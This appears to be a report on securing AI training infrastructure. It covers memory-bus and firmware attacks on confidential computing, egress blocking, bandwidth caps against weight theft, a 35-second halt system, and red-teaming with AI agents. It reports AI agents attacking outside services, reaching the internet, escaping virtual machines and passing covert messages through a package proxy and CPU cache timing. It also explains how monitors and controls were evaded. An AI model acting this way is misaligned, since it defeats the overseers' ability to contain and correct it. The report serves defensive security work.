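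Some public offerings are aimed at smaller jobs. *Securing AI at Enterprise Scale* (Messenger and Kularathna, 2026) describes Google's confidential machines with H100 and RTX PRO 6000 GPUs and presents them as machines for inference.

### Physical attacks in 2025

Confidential computing depends on memory encryption in the main processor. In 2025, researchers attacked that encryption with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. The Hacker News (2025) reported on Battering RAM, an attack that uses a $50 interposer to redirect memory addresses, letting an attacker corrupt encrypted data or restore old data. It affected AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's older SGX on servers with DDR4 memory. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers worked on the attack, warned that maintenance staff or a government could carry it out without leaving a trace.

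*TEE.fail* (2026) describes an attack on DDR5, the newer type of memory that servers for current AI chips generally use. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, using tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. Schneier, in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, relays an estimate that the attack takes three minutes.

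The encryption is weak because it is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. To sign a message, an Intel program first filled a table with known numbers, then looked up certain entries depending on its secret key. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each entry and matched later reads against this list. This showed them which entries the program used, and from that they could reconstruct the key.

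They could use that key to sign false attestation reports for TDX. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. A customer's checks would then have passed while the job ran on a GPU with no protection. In the laboratory's example, the key server would have sent the decryption key to the attacker. On AMD's newest processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine.

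Intel and AMD do not plan to fix this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. It lists the Xeon 6 family, which includes the processor in Asad and Grunseid's server, among the affected products. Intel also told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption with an update. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats these attacks as out of scope.

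The vendors had already stated this limit, so the attack does not contradict their claims. NVIDIA's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated" physical attacks but include basic ones, and they list preventing data leaks through memory-bus interposers among NVIDIA's goals. An attack with second-hand parts and a soldering iron is hard to call sophisticated. The leak is in Intel's and AMD's processors, but NVIDIA's protection relies on them.

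### New attacks and fixes in 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) made the physical attack more practical with an interposer that is built from $159 of parts and works at DDR5's full speed. An attacker can install it in minutes and do the rest through software. The device drops selected writes to memory, so the processor continues to use old data. The encryption does not show whether data is current.

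The researchers used this on TDX to put a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which let the hypervisor read that machine's memory. They could also give their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one. A stronger TDX integrity setting would prevent the first attack but not the second.

Several other attacks in 2026 needed no extra hardware. This makes them more relevant to an intruder who has taken over a hypervisor remotely.

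| Attack | Made public | What the attacker must control | Result on AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | January | The host | Run code inside the virtual machine |
| Fabricked | April | The host | Read and change memory, forge attestation |
| Skyfall | November | The hypervisor | Read data |
| Mior | November | The hypervisor and BIOS | Read and change memory, forge attestation |

*Mior* (2026) explains one way this can happen. When an AMD server starts, a security processor sets up a table recording which virtual machine owns each page of memory. The attack changes the routing inside the chip, so the security processor writes to a device the attacker controls instead of to memory. The processor's checks still pass, but the real table is never set up. Tom's Hardware reports that the Fabricked attack also exploited this internal routing and worked every time.

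Unlike the memory-bus attacks, these have fixes. SecurityWeek reports that AMD rated StackWarp low severity and had patches for its server processors from July 2025, months before the disclosure. For the November attacks, The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* lists processor updates dated 12 August, but AMD planned to give server makers the remaining firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Many servers are therefore probably still vulnerable to Mior. The tenant relies on the operator to install these updates, so the tenant's key server should reject any processor whose report shows old firmware.

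Researchers have also found a weakness in how customers connect to an attested machine. An attacker can divert the connection so that a customer checks a genuine server but sends data to a compromised one, according to SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

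Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers list the processors they know to be in secure buildings and accept only those. A laboratory that rents the same servers for months could do this easily. The list would stop an attacker from using a key extracted from a machine elsewhere, but it would not protect against an operator that tampers with a listed processor.

### Confidential computing or a dedicated cluster

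A laboratory could instead rent a whole cluster, run its own control plane and give the provider's staff very little access. This removes other tenants and keeps direct transfers between GPUs in different servers. Engineers also keep their usual tools, whereas confidential mode disables GPU profiling, which they use to find out why a job is slow. NVIDIA also warns that some CUDA features do not work in confidential mode.

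The 13-week run on 8,192 GPUs considered earlier would cost about $54 million, so a 13% slowdown from confidential computing would add about $7 million, not counting any delay between servers. If stolen weights would cost the company $1 billion, confidential computing would have to reduce the chance of theft by at least 0.7 percentage points to pay for itself. It could plausibly do so on a badly run cluster, but on a well-run one the company might gain more security by spending the $7 million on guards, monitoring and separate credentials.

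A dedicated cluster still has an operator who maintains the servers and their BMCs. Confidential computing helps protect against an administrator who can log in to the host but cannot physically open the server. It would also make customers' memory harder to read after a breach like NHN Cloud's, if the processors had current firmware.

Confidential computing is a much less convincing defense against a hostile operator, because the operator controls both the host software and the building, and the physical attacks require both. A company that would not trust its provider with unencrypted weights should therefore hesitate to rely on confidential computing alone.

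For a large run across many servers, a dedicated cluster with strict physical security is currently the better choice. Confidential computing suits work that fits in one server, such as fine-tuning a model on medical records. A laboratory with a dedicated cluster could also use confidential virtual machines for its smaller jobs and for the key server, where a slowdown of 10% would hardly matter.

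## Cutting training off from the internet at AI laboratories

A laboratory with a dedicated cluster still has to control egress, the traffic that leaves the cluster. An outside intruder, a dishonest employee or an AI agent inside the training job can steal model weights over a network only by sending them out, so restricting egress hinders all three. It also limits the damage an agent can do to other people's computers.

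### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed in 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it first stopped running its most advanced models in research cluster jobs that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. The company then checked each type of job before letting it resume.

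On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI wanted to confirm that it had closed the gap and to attack its own defences again before resuming.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, states that the company now trains its frontier (most advanced) models without live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists three barriers: a sandbox that restricts what the model can use, a virtual machine, and network and cloud settings that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) alone to prevent harm, because models in research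 have not finished their safety training and take far more actions than people can review individually.

Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations in October after Claude took unintended actions on real websites. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) also mentions the suspension. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an earlier measure, a program that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting online. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

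The laboratories publish less about how they protect weights from human thieves. OpenAI (2025) lists strict access controls, internal and external penetration tests, and rewards for reporting flaws. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a stricter security standard meant to make weights harder to steal, which included early limits on outbound bandwidth. These descriptions give outsiders little to check. OpenAI's 2026 accounts are more specific, although most of the figures come from OpenAI itself.

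### Blocking outbound traffic by default

Default-deny rules can also limit outbound traffic to approved destinations, and the baseline of controls that NIST adapted for supercomputers includes this restriction. RAND, a US research organisation, recommends dividing networks to isolate sensitive infrastructure and using firewalls and intrusion detection in cloud training environments.

The internet block has to sit outside the node, where an intruder with root access to the node cannot disable it. In NIST's four-zone design, it naturally belongs in the access zone, which connects the cluster to other networks. But Guo and Tomlinson note that storage in an AI data centre often collects data from outside systems and may share models with outside parties. An operator who guards only the access zone could therefore miss a direct connection between storage and the internet.

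Approving a destination is risky if anyone can upload to it. The criminals who attacked Ray clusters kept their instructions on public code sites, and a thief could also send data to one. Approving a cloud provider's storage service can let a job write to an attacker's account there unless the rule also limits which accounts the job can use.

Few laboratories can do without outside connections. Kitson reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation impractical for now because some monitoring and testing need these connections. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), a Chinese article, mentions connections for measurements, logs and identity checks. In OpenAI's tests, agents got a measurement service to contact an outside address for them. Such a service should send data only to fixed destinations and refuse any address that a job supplies.

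OpenAI's stated aim is that breaking into one job or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet. One way to do this is to have the measurement service send its data to a second machine with different software and credentials, and to give only that machine an outside connection.

Giving each job its own credentials helps too, because staff can revoke a stolen credential without stopping other work. OpenAI says it has also reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that people or programs hold permanently instead of requesting when needed.

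### Bringing in packages and data

Researchers constantly need new software packages. RAND recommends repositories that vet packages before anyone uses them. A private mirror can do this, but a package proxy is more convenient because it downloads a missing package when a job requests it. The proxy must connect to both the internet and the training jobs, so a flaw in it can give those jobs a route to the internet.

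The agents in the July incident exploited this kind of service. According to 日本時事新聞, they also wrote files to it so that agents OpenAI meant to keep apart could exchange messages. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, writes that an OpenAI team saw one of the messages in late May but did nothing. OpenAI responded only in July, when heavy traffic crashed the service. OpenAI then rebuilt the server without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

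A laboratory should patch a package proxy as urgently as it would a server on the open internet. Jobs should be able to read packages but not add or change them, and a separate account should publish new ones after their signatures and digests have been checked. The proxy should also hide download counts, comments and anything else that one job can change and another can read. A mirror with no internet connection is safer still, if it is updated often enough for security fixes to reach the jobs.

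Data can enter the cluster through an import station, a machine outside the cluster that downloads files. The station scans them for malware, rejects formats that can run code, such as pickle, and records a digest of each file before sending the files inward over a one-way link. The strictest kind of link is a data diode, often an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The receiver cannot send a request for missing data, so the sender adds extra data for repairing errors, and the receiver checks each file against its digest.

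Scanning will not reliably detect text written to teach a model bad behaviour. One-way import also fails to keep data in if training jobs and the import station can write to the same storage folder, since a job could leave stolen data there for the station to send out.

According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI saves real web pages and indexes them so that models can practise searching and browsing without contacting the original sites. All its frontier reinforcement learning, in which models attempt tasks and learn from their scores, now works this way. Stored pages also make tests repeatable, because they do not change between runs, and they spare website owners the kind of traffic that caused alarm during the Apertus crawl.

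### Limiting how fast data can leave

A bandwidth cap limits the speed of any outbound traffic that is still allowed. This can make stealing model weights very slow without blocking the logs and measurements a job has to send, which are usually far smaller. Copying out one terabyte of weights would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, but about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

| Total outbound limit | 1 TB of weights | The same weights compressed to 250 GB |
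|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |

The last column shows how compression weakens the cap. A thief who stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 can steal the model in a quarter of the time, and the compressed model is usually a little worse but still useful.

A limit on outbound bandwidth is also weaker when a cluster has several exits. A thief who uses ten exits, each limited to 1 megabit per second, can send data out at 10 megabits per second. If an operator applies that limit to each of 1,000 servers instead of to the whole cluster, the total is 1 gigabit per second, and a thief can send out a terabyte in just over two hours.

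Legitimate bulk transfers are harder to control. Suppose a laboratory copies 500 GB of checkpoints and logs to another site every day and exempts this traffic from the cap. A thief who hides 10 GB a day in it, 2% of the total, can move data out nearly as fast as over a 1 megabit per second connection. The laboratory should send such transfers to one fixed destination by a separate route and check the outgoing files against a list of what the job was supposed to send. It can also require a second person to approve exports of weights.

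A cap only delays a theft, so its value depends on how soon someone notices. For a laboratory to have 30 days to detect the theft of the 250 GB copy, the total limit has to be about 0.77 megabits per second. The attacker at NHN Cloud had more than six days before Payco's data left. In six days at 1 megabit per second, an attacker could take about 65 GB, which is more than the roughly 38 GB that a 4-bit copy of the largest Apertus model would take up. The same cap would protect a terabyte-sized model fairly well. It would do almost nothing to protect smaller secrets, since 50 MB of training code could leave in under seven minutes.

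A tight cap on outgoing traffic can also slow downloads, because the receiving computer has to send confirmations of the data that arrives. These often amount to 1 or 2% of the volume downloaded. A cap of 1 megabit per second could therefore limit downloads on the same connection to 100 megabits per second or less. At that rate, the 63 TB of Apertus text would take at least 58 days to arrive. The separate import route avoids this problem.

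### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

No set of network rules will block everything, so a laboratory also needs to be able to stop a job quickly. OpenAI's monitoring detected the September problem within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it still took two and a half hours to stop the agent (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

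OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system of the same name that connects to every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. The system acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. 日本時事新聞 explains that the 35 seconds come from a cache in which the servers briefly store each job's permission to run. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

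If Control Room fails, the models' output stops too, so an attacker cannot escape a halt order by crashing Control Room. But a fault in Control Room, or an intruder who gained control of it, could stop all of OpenAI's frontier research.

The 35 seconds start only when a person decides to act or an automatic rule is triggered. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detected something worrying. It expected staff to pause the job if they could not rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. Under the November rules, a job stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. False alarms will interrupt some runs, but a short stop does little harm if the job can save its work first.

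A training cluster needs a bandwidth cap even if its operator can halt a job quickly. In 35 seconds, a connection of 400 gigabits per second, like the one at the Swiss centre, can carry 1.75 TB, whereas one limited to 1 megabit per second can carry about 4.4 MB. Programs that a model has already started may also keep running after its output is stopped, so the operator should close the job's network connections and freeze its virtual machines at the same time. Freezing the machines also preserves their memory for investigators.

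### Testing the barriers with AI agents

OpenAI continually has teams of its strongest models look for ways out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, covers an early round of these tests, which Kitson says used hundreds of billions of tokens. Some agents escaped from their virtual machines by combining several bugs. OpenAI then contributed fixes to the Linux kernel, gVisor, Kata Containers and Moby, the open-source project behind Docker.

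Other agents passed messages between virtual machines on the same server by changing how quickly the processor could read cached data, much like the covert channels between GPU slices. 虎嗅网 reports that most of these tests gave the agents hints about the method. Some critics complained that OpenAI had given the agents all the tools, while others thought a test should favour the attacker. The second view makes more sense when the aim is to find weaknesses, because a later model may not need the hints. But the tests do not show how often an agent would try this without instructions. Where two jobs must not communicate, the simplest precaution is to run them on different servers.

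OpenAI says its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get around its controls, but that claim can only cover the attempts it knows about. OpenAI accepts that stronger models may find new weaknesses. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that a laboratory should have to document its safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such evidence is reliable only if its assumptions hold, and IANS quotes OpenAI as saying that its earlier safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

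### What isolation costs researchers

OpenAI wrote in August that its new requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many jobs involving its Astra model had yet to move to the new environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as generating the model output it checked.

Pauses can cost more than the controls. At $3 per GPU-hour, leaving 8,192 GPUs idle for 11 days, about the length of the September pause, would cost roughly $6.5 million, although a laboratory could use some of them for other work.

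Researchers also lose time in smaller ways. They may have to wait for someone to approve a package, and they cannot use outside debugging services or check a result against a new web page. If approvals take days, people will look for ways around the controls. A laboratory can make this less likely by automatically approving common packages that pass its checks and by giving staff ordinary internet access on separate computers.

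### Which jobs need live access

Early training on stored text does not need the live internet once the data and software are in place. The debate over cutting access is mainly about agents that learn to use websites. A stored copy of the web is enough for much of their searching and reading, but it lacks current news, and a saved page cannot respond realistically when an agent logs in or buys something. Developers can build imitation websites for such tasks, but models trained only on imitations may do worse on real sites and may learn to recognise when they are in a test.

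Kitson reports that OpenAI will keep the restriction until it has developed stronger security measures. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) attributes the restriction to the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure. OpenAI still gives models internet access before public release, when employees start using them for ordinary work. The models can then also reach its Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI calls this move to internal use a major change in risk, and it requires a safety review first and monitors all use.

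A laboratory that needs live access sooner can keep the internet connection away from the model's weights. The model runs on servers with no route to the internet and exchanges only text with a browser on a separate, disposable machine. An intruder who takes over the browser still has to break into the model's servers to steal anything large. This does not stop the model from misusing the websites it visits, so the laboratory should also limit which sites the browser can open and block purchases, messages and uploads unless the task requires them. Even with those limits, a training job that takes millions of actions without human review relies heavily on monitoring, so a stored copy of the websites is safer.
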